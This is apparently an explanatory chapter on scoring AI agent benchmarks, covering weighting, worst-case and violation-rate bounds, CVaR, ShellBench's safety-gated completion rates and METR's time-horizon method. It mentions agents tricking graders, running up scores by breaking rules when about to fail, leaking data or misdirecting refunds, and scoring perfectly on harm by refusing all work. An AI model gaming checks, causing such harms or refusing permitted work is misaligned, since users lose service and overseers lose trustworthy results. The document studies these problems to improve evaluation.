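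Some benchmarks have more tasks than a given decision requires. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) replayed published results to find what share of the tasks would usually lead to the same conclusions as the full set. The share was 15% for AppWorld, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified. Those conclusions could still be wrong, because the full set may be too small or contain faulty tasks.

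### How weights change the average

A benchmark with several categories can count every task equally or every category equally. τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and Yao and colleagues gave the two categories equal weight in their overall average. Weighting by task instead changes the order of two of the models they tested in 2024:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Equal categories | Equal tasks |
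|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2% | 35.2% | 48.2% | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 26.3% | 27.6% | 27.0% | 26.7% |
| Mistral Large | 30.7% | 22.4% | 26.6% | 28.2% |

Neither average is more correct in general. The number of tasks in a category often reflects how easy they were to write, but equal weights for categories are just as arbitrary unless users need both kinds of work equally often.

Pooling runs can unintentionally give some tasks more weight than others. If an evaluator runs each hard task ten times and each easy task twice, a hard task counts five times as much as an easy one in the pooled rate. Averaging the runs within each task before averaging across tasks prevents this.

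An overall average can also hide a category in which an agent scores zero. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) sorts its analytical tasks into three groups: "go", "divert" and "stop". On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero.

A business can avoid arbitrary weights by using its own mix of work. ThinkingBox's five categories are nearly the same size, so its overall average suits a company that needs all five about equally. Suppose a travel company's work is 80% hotel bookings and 20% retail. Claude Opus 5 completes 50.0% of the booking runs and 80.7% of the retail runs, compared with 68.1% and 76.3% for GPT-5.4. The weighted rates are:

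- Claude Opus 5: 0.8 × 50.0% + 0.2 × 80.7% = 56%;
- GPT-5.4: 0.8 × 68.1% + 0.2 × 76.3% = 70%.

With the new weights, GPT-5.4 is well ahead, although Claude Opus 5 leads the benchmark overall. The new weights also make the score less precise. Claude Opus 5's standard error rises from 1.9 to 3.6 points because its score now depends mostly on 104 booking tasks.

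## Scoring by the worst case

Giving hotel bookings more weight changes a company's average, but in any average, good runs can still make up for bad ones. Worst-case scoring prevents this by counting only the lowest result in a group. What it measures depends on the group:

- the *worst run* is the lowest-scoring of several runs under the same conditions;
- the *worst condition* is the setting in which the agent completes the fewest tasks, for example when customers word their requests differently, the refund tool times out or a tool's fields have new names;
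- the *worst harm* is the most serious damage in any run, including runs that completed the task.

An agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. For example, it might issue every refund correctly in every condition but once give a customer a stranger's address. Its completion rate would be perfect even in its worst condition, and the leak would show up only in a record of harm.

### Why the worst run depends on the size of the test

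Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule in 1% of its runs. The chance of seeing at least one violation in n independent runs is 1 − 0.99ⁿ:

| Runs in the test | Chance of at least one violation |
|---|---|
| 20 | 18% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 500 | 99% |

The same agent looks flawless in most small tests and dangerous in almost every large one, so a developer could improve its worst result by testing less. Pass^k avoids this by fixing the number of runs, k. For violations, it's better to report a rate with an upper bound.

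If an agent breaks no rules in n runs, the upper bound at 95% confidence is:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

When a test has no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean runs and 0.1% after 3,000. One violation in 300 runs raises it from 1% to about 1.6%. Scoring by this bound gives developers a reason to test more, because more clean runs lower it.

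Very low failure rates are still hard to demonstrate. Rabanser and colleagues cite an industrial standard whose strictest level requires a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. Showing this by testing alone would take about 300,000 runs without a dangerous failure.

The formula also assumes independent runs. If the 300 runs are five attempts at each of 60 tasks, and whether the agent breaks the rule depends entirely on the task, only 60 results are independent, and the upper bound for new tasks is about 5%.

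Outside a test, people often know the number of failures but not the number of attempts. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that failure counts can be turned into rates only if someone has recorded the exposure, such as hours of work or tool calls. Two misdirected refunds in a month could be two out of 50 refunds or two out of 50,000.

### Measuring the size of the damage

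A violation rate treats a $25 mistake and a $200 mistake alike. If the evaluator can estimate the loss from each run, two other measures describe the worst part of the results. The 95th percentile, a *quantile*, is the loss that 95% of runs don't exceed. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss in the worst share of runs. With the losses sorted from largest to smallest, and m the number of runs in that share:

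CVaR = (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_m) / m

Suppose agent E handles 99% of refunds correctly but sends $200 to a stranger in the other 1%. Agent F never sends money to a stranger, but in 10% of its runs it refunds the whole $65 order instead of just the $40 kettle, which costs the shop $25.

| Measure | E | F | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $2.00 | $2.50 | E |
| 95th percentile | $0 | $25 | E |
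| Average of the worst 5% (CVaR) | $40 | $25 | F |
| Largest possible loss | $200 | $25 | F |

The 95th percentile does not reflect E's failures because they occur in fewer than 5% of runs. CVaR includes them, but the ranking depends on the share of runs averaged. If the evaluator averages the worst 10% of runs instead of the worst 5%, E ranks ahead of F again, at $20 to $25.

CVaR doesn't automatically get worse as the test grows, but small samples make it very noisy. In a test of 100 runs, the worst 5% is just five runs. E's measured CVaR would be $0 in about 37% of such tests, $40 in another 37%, and $80 or more in the rest.

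### Twelve measures of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured several kinds of bad result separately. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. One was GAIA, whose 165 questions require agents to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps. The other was the set of 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known faults. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions, and the researchers also tested it under altered conditions. They calculated twelve measures in four groups:

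| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and use similar resources |
| Robustness | how much of its normal completion rate the agent keeps with tool faults, altered interfaces or reworded instructions |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, whether it is more confident when it succeeds, and a combined measure of both (the Brier score) |
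| Safety | the share of runs without a violation, and how severe the violations are |

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups. Over the 24 months of model releases, it rose much less than accuracy did, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they did not get noticeably better at recognising which answers were wrong.

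Part of the gap may come from how the score works. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so they had little room to improve on them. The score for consistent outcomes, described in the previous section, can fall as an agent gets better. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 10% to 50%, that score drops from 0.64 to 0.

### Finding the worst condition

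To test robustness, the researchers had a language model reword each task in five ways, using the kinds of typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments that real users write. They also changed date formats, renamed tool fields, and made tools fail with timeouts and other errors. Most models handled the tool failures and interface changes well. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

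The results for tool faults may be too favourable. The test software starts a fault in 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call itself up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time, so if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the agent saw a fault in only about 2% of its calls.

The robustness score is also an average. An agent that keeps all of its completion rate under two conditions and 70% of it under the third scores 0.90, although customers who encounter the third condition get much worse service. A worst-condition score would give the same agent 0.70.

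Even then, a ratio can favour a weak agent. An agent that completes 40% of tasks under every condition gets a perfect robustness score of 1, while one that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.80. The second agent still completes far more tasks in its worst condition, so an evaluator should report the completion rates.

The lowest score across several conditions also depends on how many conditions the evaluator tries. Suppose an agent's true completion rate is 70% under every condition, and the evaluator makes 130 independent runs under each. By chance alone, the lowest observed rate would on average be about 3 points too low with three conditions and about 6 points too low with ten. Naming the conditions in advance and rerunning the worst one gives a fairer figure.

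### Whether safety belongs in the average

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because severe violations are rare, and an average would hide them. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. They report safety separately and treat any deterioration as a hard constraint.

Their safety score has two steps. A language model, GPT-4o, looks for violations in each run and rates their severity, which the researchers convert to a weight of 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high). Only the most severe violation in a run counts, so minor mistakes can't dilute a serious one. The score then combines all the runs:

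safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation) × (average severity of those runs)

The safety score uses the worst case within each run but then averages across runs, so the argument against averaging applies to it too. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs scores 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. An agent whose only violations are low-severity ones in 4% of its runs gets the same score, 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99.

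Keeping safety separate stops an agent from making up for violations with good results elsewhere. If all four groups were averaged equally, a rise of 0.1 in consistency would cancel a fall of 0.1 in safety. But when safety is left out of the overall score, anyone who reads only that score learns nothing about safety. The separate score helps only if someone enforces a limit on it. In the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, the same team recommends setting minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent.

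For catastrophic failures, that limit should apply to the upper bound on the rate of severe violations instead of the combined score. The τ-bench part of the study is too small to set a strict limit. Even if an agent had no severe violations in 130 runs, its true rate could be as high as 2.3%. If violations always occur on the same tasks, there are only 26 independent results, and the bound rises to about 11%.

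The severity weights need checking too. GPT-4o's instructions label ratings of 6 to 8 out of 10, which cover exposing personal data, "high" severity, but the scoring formula counts them as medium and gives them half the weight of the worst violations. Anyone who sets a limit on "high-severity violations" has to know which definition applies.

In the τ-bench results, recent models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, so a shop would have good reason to set its own limit for them.

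### What strict and average scores encourage

An agent can easily get a perfect worst-harm score by doing nothing. If it passes every refund to a human colleague, it never sends money to a stranger, but it also completes no refunds. A strict rule can also fail to distinguish between useful agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) tested three agents on 12 ordinary tasks that involved a risk of leaking data. No agent was both fully correct and fully safe on all 12, so a score that required this would give all three agents zero.

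An average has the opposite weakness, because many successes can outweigh a disaster. Suppose each success earns 1 point and each disaster loses 10. An agent with 99 successes and one disaster in 100 runs averages 0.89 points. A more careful agent that completes 80 runs and harmlessly hands over the rest averages only 0.80. The penalty would have to exceed 19 points for the careful agent to score higher. Choosing a penalty means deciding how many completed refunds are worth one disaster. Many evaluators would rather set a maximum rate of disasters first and then compare completion rates.

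### Counting only completions that follow the rules

An evaluator can also count a run as complete only if the agent finished the task without breaking any rules. An agent then gets no credit for refusing work it should do or for breaking a rule to finish.

ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks for personal assistants, scores agents this way. Agents work with emails, calendars, receipts and other files, some of them outdated or misleading. Ninety of the tasks have written criteria, 340 for correctness and 381 for safety. A run passes only if it meets all of its task's criteria. One safety criterion forbids recommending a duplicate payment. The launch announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), covered 53,100 runs by 12 models in November. A later edition of the paper, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), expands this to 84,600 runs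 by 19 models in five harnesses.

Agents met every correctness criterion in 40,871 runs, but in 4,560 of these (11.2%) they failed a safety criterion. Another ten had an unclear safety result, which left 36,301 full passes. These counts give three different completion rates:

| Completion rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring safety | correct runs / all runs | 48.3% |
| Counting violations as failures | correct runs without a violation / all runs | 42.9% |
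| Leaving out runs with violations | correct runs without a violation / runs without a violation | 51.7% |

ShellBench uses the second. The third gives the highest result, even though it sounds strict. It leaves out runs that broke a safety rule, and most of those runs had also got the task wrong, so their failures aren't counted. An agent could raise its score by breaking a rule whenever it was about to fail.

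Counting violations as failures also changes which model leads. The first column of results here follows from the other two:

| Model | Correct | Correct without a violation | Share of correct runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 68.1% | 58.7% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.8% | 62.5% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.4% | 61.9% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 66.1% | 61.4% | 7.1% |
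| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61.4% | 58.8% | 4.2% |

Gemini 4 Carbon gets the most tasks right but ranks fifth when the score includes safety. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest share of violations among its correct runs but trails three models because it gets fewer tasks right.

An agent can fail a safety criterion by leaving something out as well as by doing something harmful. In one task, agents failed a safety criterion in 646 of 846 runs because their plan didn't properly cover a child's school pickup, and not mentioning the pickup was enough to fail. Counting omissions makes it harder for an agent to look safe by doing little, but it also puts omissions and harmful actions in the same total. With the Claude Code harness, Muse Wonder Full failed a safety criterion in 26.0% of runs, compared with 10% to 13% in the other harnesses. It failed every criterion in 18.9% of its Claude Code runs, probably because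 it delivered nothing.

The measured violation rate also depends on the judge, GPT-6.1 Sol. When people checked a sample of its safety verdicts, they agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 failures, so many reported violations may be false alarms. The judge also misses some real violations. Because it passes far more criteria than it fails, even a low rate of misses could offset the false alarms, and the true violation rate could be higher or lower than 11.2%.

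Koc and colleagues don't measure severity, so a leaked password and a forgotten pickup count the same. A shop choosing between agents would need to know how often each one causes the kinds of harm the shop can't accept.

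## How scores fall as tasks get longer

The refund task takes six steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 94% of the time. That 94% is a poor predictor of how well the same agent would handle a whole day's returns in one run.

### A hundred steps at 99% each

Let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right, and T the number of steps. Suppose that every step is equally hard, that the steps don't affect one another and that any mistake ruins the run. Then:

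success rate = pᵀ

At p = 0.99, the agent succeeds 90% of the time over 10 steps, 37% over 100 and 13% over 200. Small improvements in p therefore make a large difference on long tasks. At p = 0.999, the agent completes 100 steps about as often as it completes 10 at p = 0.99.

Real runs rarely meet these conditions. In each row of this table, the run has 100 steps and the agent gets an average of 1% of them wrong:

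| How the mistakes occur | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Equal, independent steps and no recovery | 37% |
| The agent repairs nine mistakes in ten | 90% |
| Half the runs have a 2% risk at each step, the other half have none | 57% |
| One step succeeds 10% of the time, the other 99 succeed 99.9% of the time | 9% |

An agent's ability to recover from mistakes has the biggest effect on how much its score falls as tasks get longer. But each repair takes extra steps, and some mistakes, such as sending $40 to a stranger, can't be undone.

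Correlated mistakes raise the success rate because they cluster in some runs and leave more of the others without any. A run with five mistakes counts as only one failure. But correlation does harm when it prevents recovery, for example because the agent keeps building on a wrong assumption.

A task's length predicts success poorly when some steps are much harder than others. If an agent has a 9% success rate on a task with 99 easy steps and one very hard one, adding another 100 easy steps lowers that rate only to 8%. Adding a second very hard step instead would lower it to about 1%.

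### How METR measures a time horizon

Step counts depend on the harness and the log format, so METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four stages:

1. Time people on each task. METR pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to work as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
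2. Run the agent, usually six times per task. Programs and people look for runs that tricked the grader, and reviewers rescore them if necessary.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the human time t:

   success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The fit gives h, which sets the position of the curve, and β, which sets how steeply success falls. The curve crosses 50% at t = h, so h is the 50% horizon. It crosses 80% at t = h / 4^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon.

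For example, with h = 2 hours and β = 0.8, the curve predicts 84% success on 15-minute tasks and 25% on 8-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is 21 minutes.

A 2-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, measured by how long people take to do them. It doesn't describe how long the agent works, since agents usually finish tasks within their ability several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so METR compares a 2-hour task to two hours' work by a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because many people could do them at once.

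An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks near its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### Fast growth and wide error bars

In November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold each year. The longest had been about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in METR's report on the model capabilities that matter for AI research, found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

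METR had already warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its previous set of tasks. That set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, according to METR's (2026) note on modelling assumptions. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that long tasks are also more likely to have human times that were estimated rather than measured. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

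The choice of tasks can change a model's estimated horizon even when the model stays the same. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people 8 hours or longer. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The November figure of 3.6 months (about 110 days) is longer, but METR has since changed its tasks again, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that progress has slowed.

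The estimated horizons also depend on the choice of curve. With a logistic curve, a few failures on the easiest tasks make the fitted slope too shallow, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. In the most extreme case, a published 50% horizon of 10 hours would become 6.5 hours, and an 80% horizon of 1 hour would become 2 hours.

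In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) questioned whether multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. They fitted a flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took humans longer were barely harder for the systems. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

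The human times are uncertain as well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same amount doesn't affect their growth rate. But METR may have given harder tasks to more capable people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and could distort the doubling time too. Testing this would require data that METR hasn't published.

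### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

The *hazard* is the chance of failing at the next moment of a task, given no failure so far. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard per minute of human time. The success rate then halves every time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, the agent's half-life h:

success rate = (1/2)^(t/h)

This is pᵀ with task length measured in minutes instead of steps. It implies that the 80% horizon is 0.32h, where h is the 50% horizon, and that the 99% horizon is about h/69.

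Ord changed his mind in February 2026, concluding that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, traces this change to analyses that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull:

success rate = (1/2)^((t/h)^a)

With a = 1, this is Ord's original model. One analysis found values of a between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, and a value below 1 means that the hazard of the fitted curve falls. The differences are large away from the 50% point, even if every curve has the same 50% horizon of 10 hours:

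| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, a = 0.7 | 2.0 hours | 1.4 minutes | 16% |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 1.9 minutes | 25% |

A curve of this kind can fall even if no single task gets safer as the agent works. Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a constant 50% risk of failure per hour and the other half a constant 10% risk. Among runs that haven't yet failed, the average hazard is 30% in the first hour, 24% in the second and 10% by the tenth, because nearly all the runs left by then are on the easier tasks.

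Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao shows that, in a standard model where the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, a logistic curve with β = 0.8 could come from tasks whose hazard falls, stays constant or rises, provided the tasks differ enough in difficulty. A curve with β above 1 requires a rising hazard, but no logistic or Weibull curve can rule out a rising hazard, however precisely METR measures the curve. Readers can tell which case applies from the two horizons, because β is 1 or less when the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon.

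### What repeated runs add

Running each task more than once provides some of the missing information. If every task has a steeply rising hazard, the overall curve can fall gently only when tasks differ greatly in difficulty. In that case, two runs of the same task will usually have the same result. If all tasks of a given length are equally hard, one run's result doesn't help predict the other's.

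Zhao turns this into a measurement. Let a now describe the hazard within each task, falling if it is below 1 and rising if it is above 1. In Zhao's model, the chance that two runs of a task of length t both succeed equals the chance that a single run succeeds on a task 2^(1/a) times as long. With β = 0.8, the results at the 50% horizon are:

| Hazard within each task | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
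|---|---|---|
| Falling, a = 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant, a = 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising, a = 2 | 50% | 43% |

The middle column can't distinguish these agents, but pass^2, in the last column, can.

METR's repeated runs of the same task often have the same outcome. An analysis cited by Zhao found that requiring four successes in a row shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. If the hazard (the chance of failure per unit of time) were constant within each task, the factor would be 4.

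Zhao reanalysed METR's published runs and found no statistically clear case of a falling hazard. Some results suggested a rising hazard for the strongest models. A shared technical fault could make runs launched together agree, so Zhao also compared only runs from separate batches. This comparison suggested a rising hazard for all five leading models in METR's older data and for three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used all pairs of runs but only the newer tasks on which people had been timed, the result was not clear for any of ten models.

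Even the clear results depend on what Zhao calls the *prefix assumption*, that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task of the same length. The first five hours of a 10-hour task, for example, would be as hard as a 5-hour task. METR's data can't confirm this because each task has only one length. Suppose an agent completes 80% of 5-hour tasks and 50% of 10-hour tasks. It may do equally well in the first five hours of both, then fail more often in the last five hours of the longer tasks. Or the longer tasks may be harder from the start. Both explanations fit the same whole-task results, so better statistics won't tell us which is true.

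### The same steps in a short and a long task

To test the assumption, Zhao built tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the first entry in one list, adds the first entry in another, and repeats this with the following entries. A program can check every step. The first 24 steps of the 48-step version are the same as the 24-step version, so any difference in performance on those steps must come from the longer task.

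There were four experiments, with plans fixed in advance. Each used 100 new tasks and ran each task eight times at each length. The last column shows how much less often the model got all the shared steps right when they were part of the longer task:

| Experiment | Steps | Drop on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points |
| Repeat, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points, or 12.8 with the recommended settings |
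| Search for the cause, Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model, gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but 573 of 800 long ones. In the repeat with the recommended settings, almost all of the drop came near the end of those 24 steps. The model failed on steps 19 to 24 1.8% of the time when the task ended at step 24, and 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

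The third experiment separated the possible causes. Lengthening the lists while still asking for only 24 values accounted for more than the whole drop (11.5 points), and a small benefit from an extra instruction partly offset this. The longer lists added only 144 tokens, far less text than usually causes trouble. With gpt-oss-20b, longer lists explained about half of the drop, and asking for more values also seemed to matter. That model sometimes gave no readable answer on the longest tasks, but even if all of those answers had been right, its score would have dropped by at least 22.8 points.

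These experiments show that the prefix assumption can fail, but not how often it fails in agent tests. Both models are fairly small, and the task involves no tools. A shop could run its own version, in which one customer returns a kettle and a lamp and another returns the same two items followed by eight more. If the agent gets the first two refunds wrong more often in the longer conversation, the extra items have made those refunds harder. The grader only needs to record whether everything was correct through the second refund.

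Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and presented steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The model's error rate fell back to roughly its rate on the short task. Splitting long jobs could therefore be worthwhile, provided something checks the intermediate result before the agent continues.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Two studies from 2026 measured how success falls with length, with quite different results. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested ten open models on 396 tasks, for a total of 23,392 runs in two harnesses. They sorted the tasks by estimated human time, with equal numbers of software, web research and document tasks in each group. These are the average completion rates in the simpler harness:

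| Human time | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| up to 5 minutes | 76.3% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% |

The rate falls at first and then levels off. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) instead found a decline that looked geometric, as pᵀ would predict. The study covered 10,664 runs of nine models on four kinds of artificial task, each with a set number of steps. In three, the model tracked account balances, followed a changing variable or edited a string of letters. In the fourth, an agent used a tool to follow a hidden chain of links, and could find each link only by inspecting the one before.

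Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Mittal's longer tasks contain more of the same work, while Khanal and colleagues' groups contain different tasks. Human time is also a poor measure of the work an agent has to do. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take a person just as long need 15 to 25.

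The average partial credit in each field shows what the overall average hides:

| Field | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 120 min or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

From the second-longest group of tasks to the longest, scores kept falling on software tasks but rose slightly on the other two types, so the overall average stayed nearly flat. A benchmark with only software tasks would have shown a continuing decline, while one with only document tasks would have shown almost no decline.

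Khanal and colleagues nevertheless argue that success falls faster than independent steps would predict. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks. They treat a long task as four short ones, which predicts a success rate of 0.758⁴ = 33% on the long tasks, but the model completed only 22.2%. However, eight of the ten models did better than this calculation predicts. The factor of four is also a guess. The long tasks take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and a factor of six lowers the prediction for Qwen3 30B to 19%, below its actual score. Khanal and colleagues attribute the supposed extra decline to correlated mistakes, but for a given average error rate, correlation alone would make flawless runs more common.

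Mittal's evidence for a geometric law is mixed too. A geometric curve fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But under pᵀ, doubling the number of steps should square the success rate, and the results on the hidden chain don't follow that rule:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
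| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at 8 steps. If its success rate per step had stayed the same, it would have scored about 76% at 16 steps, but it scored 13%. All the published figures for this task are close to multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may come from only 15 runs, but chance can't easily explain a gap that wide.

Mittal also reports that the share of correct steps fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises. The drop doesn't show this, because Mittal found that agents rarely recovered from a mistake. Later steps were often wrong because an earlier one was, so the share of correct steps would fall even if the hazard stayed constant. Measuring the hazard at each step requires looking only at runs with no earlier mistakes.

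The two experiments on context also seem to conflict. In Zhao's, longer lists made the early steps harder. In Mittal's, shortening the history given to the model made success fall faster as tasks got longer, which Mittal takes as evidence that the number of steps matters more than the amount of text. But shortening the history also removed some of the model's own earlier work, and the harm from losing that information could have outweighed any benefit from having less to read.

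### How far a curve can be extended

A fitted curve is safest to use for tasks of the same kind as those tested and within the same range of lengths. Even within that range, the ranking of agents can change with length. In Khanal and colleagues' study, Qwen3 30B scored 75.8% on the shortest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.7%, which gave little basis for choosing between them. On the longest tasks, Qwen3 30B scored 34.3% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.5%.

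Predictions for longer tasks depend heavily on the shape of the curve, as shown by the predictions of 6%, 16% and 25% for the same 40-hour task. Extending the curve to very high reliability is just as uncertain. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result. A shop that can tolerate only one failed refund in 100 therefore can't use a 50% horizon to decide whether an agent is reliable enough.

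Average values of p can also mislead. Mittal gives an average success rate per step of 0.61 and projects 42% success over 8 steps and 24% over 100. But 0.61⁸ is only 2%, and a single geometric curve that gave 42% at 8 steps would give about 0.002% at 100. The projections may average separate curves for different models and tasks, some of which hardly fall at all. In that case, they describe the mix of models and tasks that Mittal tested, and no particular agent would follow them.

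Splitting a long task into short ones may not raise the success rate, because every part has to succeed. Khanal and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek V3, which completed 79.8% of their longest tasks, could reach its short-task rate of 92.9% if someone divided those tasks into short ones. With three independent parts, however, the rate would be 0.929³ ≈ 80%, about the same as without splitting. Splitting helps if someone can check each part and repeat the failures. With one retry per part, each part would succeed 99.5% of the time and all three would succeed 98.5% of the time. This assumes that the check is perfect, a failed attempt does no harm, and a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt.

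## One evaluation scored in every way

Suppose an evaluator tests two fictional agents, S and V, on 100 office tasks that include refunds, written drafts and research questions. Each agent makes five runs of every task, or 500 runs in all. S is steady and V is variable, like the two agents in the discussion of repeated runs, but they also differ in speed, partial credit and safety:

- S solves the same 60 tasks in every run and never solves the other 40. It takes 40 steps per run, earns partial credit of 0.2 on each failure and breaks no rules.
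- V has a 70% chance of solving any task in any run. It takes 80 steps per run and earns 0.6 on each failure. In 1% of its runs it does severe harm, such as sending a refund to a stranger.

Before the first run, the evaluator defines a step as one model response and its tool calls, and sets a limit of 100 steps. A run succeeds only if it meets every required condition. The evaluator records severe harm separately.

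The expected results, rounded to whole tasks, look like this:

| Successes in five runs | Tasks for S | Tasks for V |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 17 |
| 4 | 0 | 36 |
| 3 | 0 | 31 |
| 2 | 0 | 13 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0 | 40 | 0 |

### Six scores from the same runs

These are the scores that the test would give on average if the evaluator repeated it many times:

| Score | S | V | Why one agent leads |
|---|---|---|---|
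| Completion rate | 0.60 | 0.70 | In each round of 100 runs, V gains 28 successes on the tasks S can't do and loses only 18 on the tasks S always solves. |
| Mean score with partial credit | 0.68 | 0.88 | V also gets further when it fails, which doubles its lead. |
| pass@4 | 0.60 | 0.99 | V almost never fails the same task four times in a row, while S gains nothing from retries. |
| pass^4 | 0.60 | 0.24 | A single failure in four runs is enough to lose a task, and V can fail on any of them. |
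| Success discounted at γ = 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.31 | V's 40 extra steps take a third off the value of each success. |
| Runs with severe harm | 0% | 1% | Only V does any. |

Each agent leads on three scores. S leads on discounted success only if the discount factor halves the value of a success within about 180 steps. Counting harmful runs as failures would barely change the completion rates, and V's would still be at least 0.69. If the evaluator instead subtracts a penalty for each harmful run, S overtakes V only when the penalty for one case of severe harm exceeds the value of ten completed tasks.

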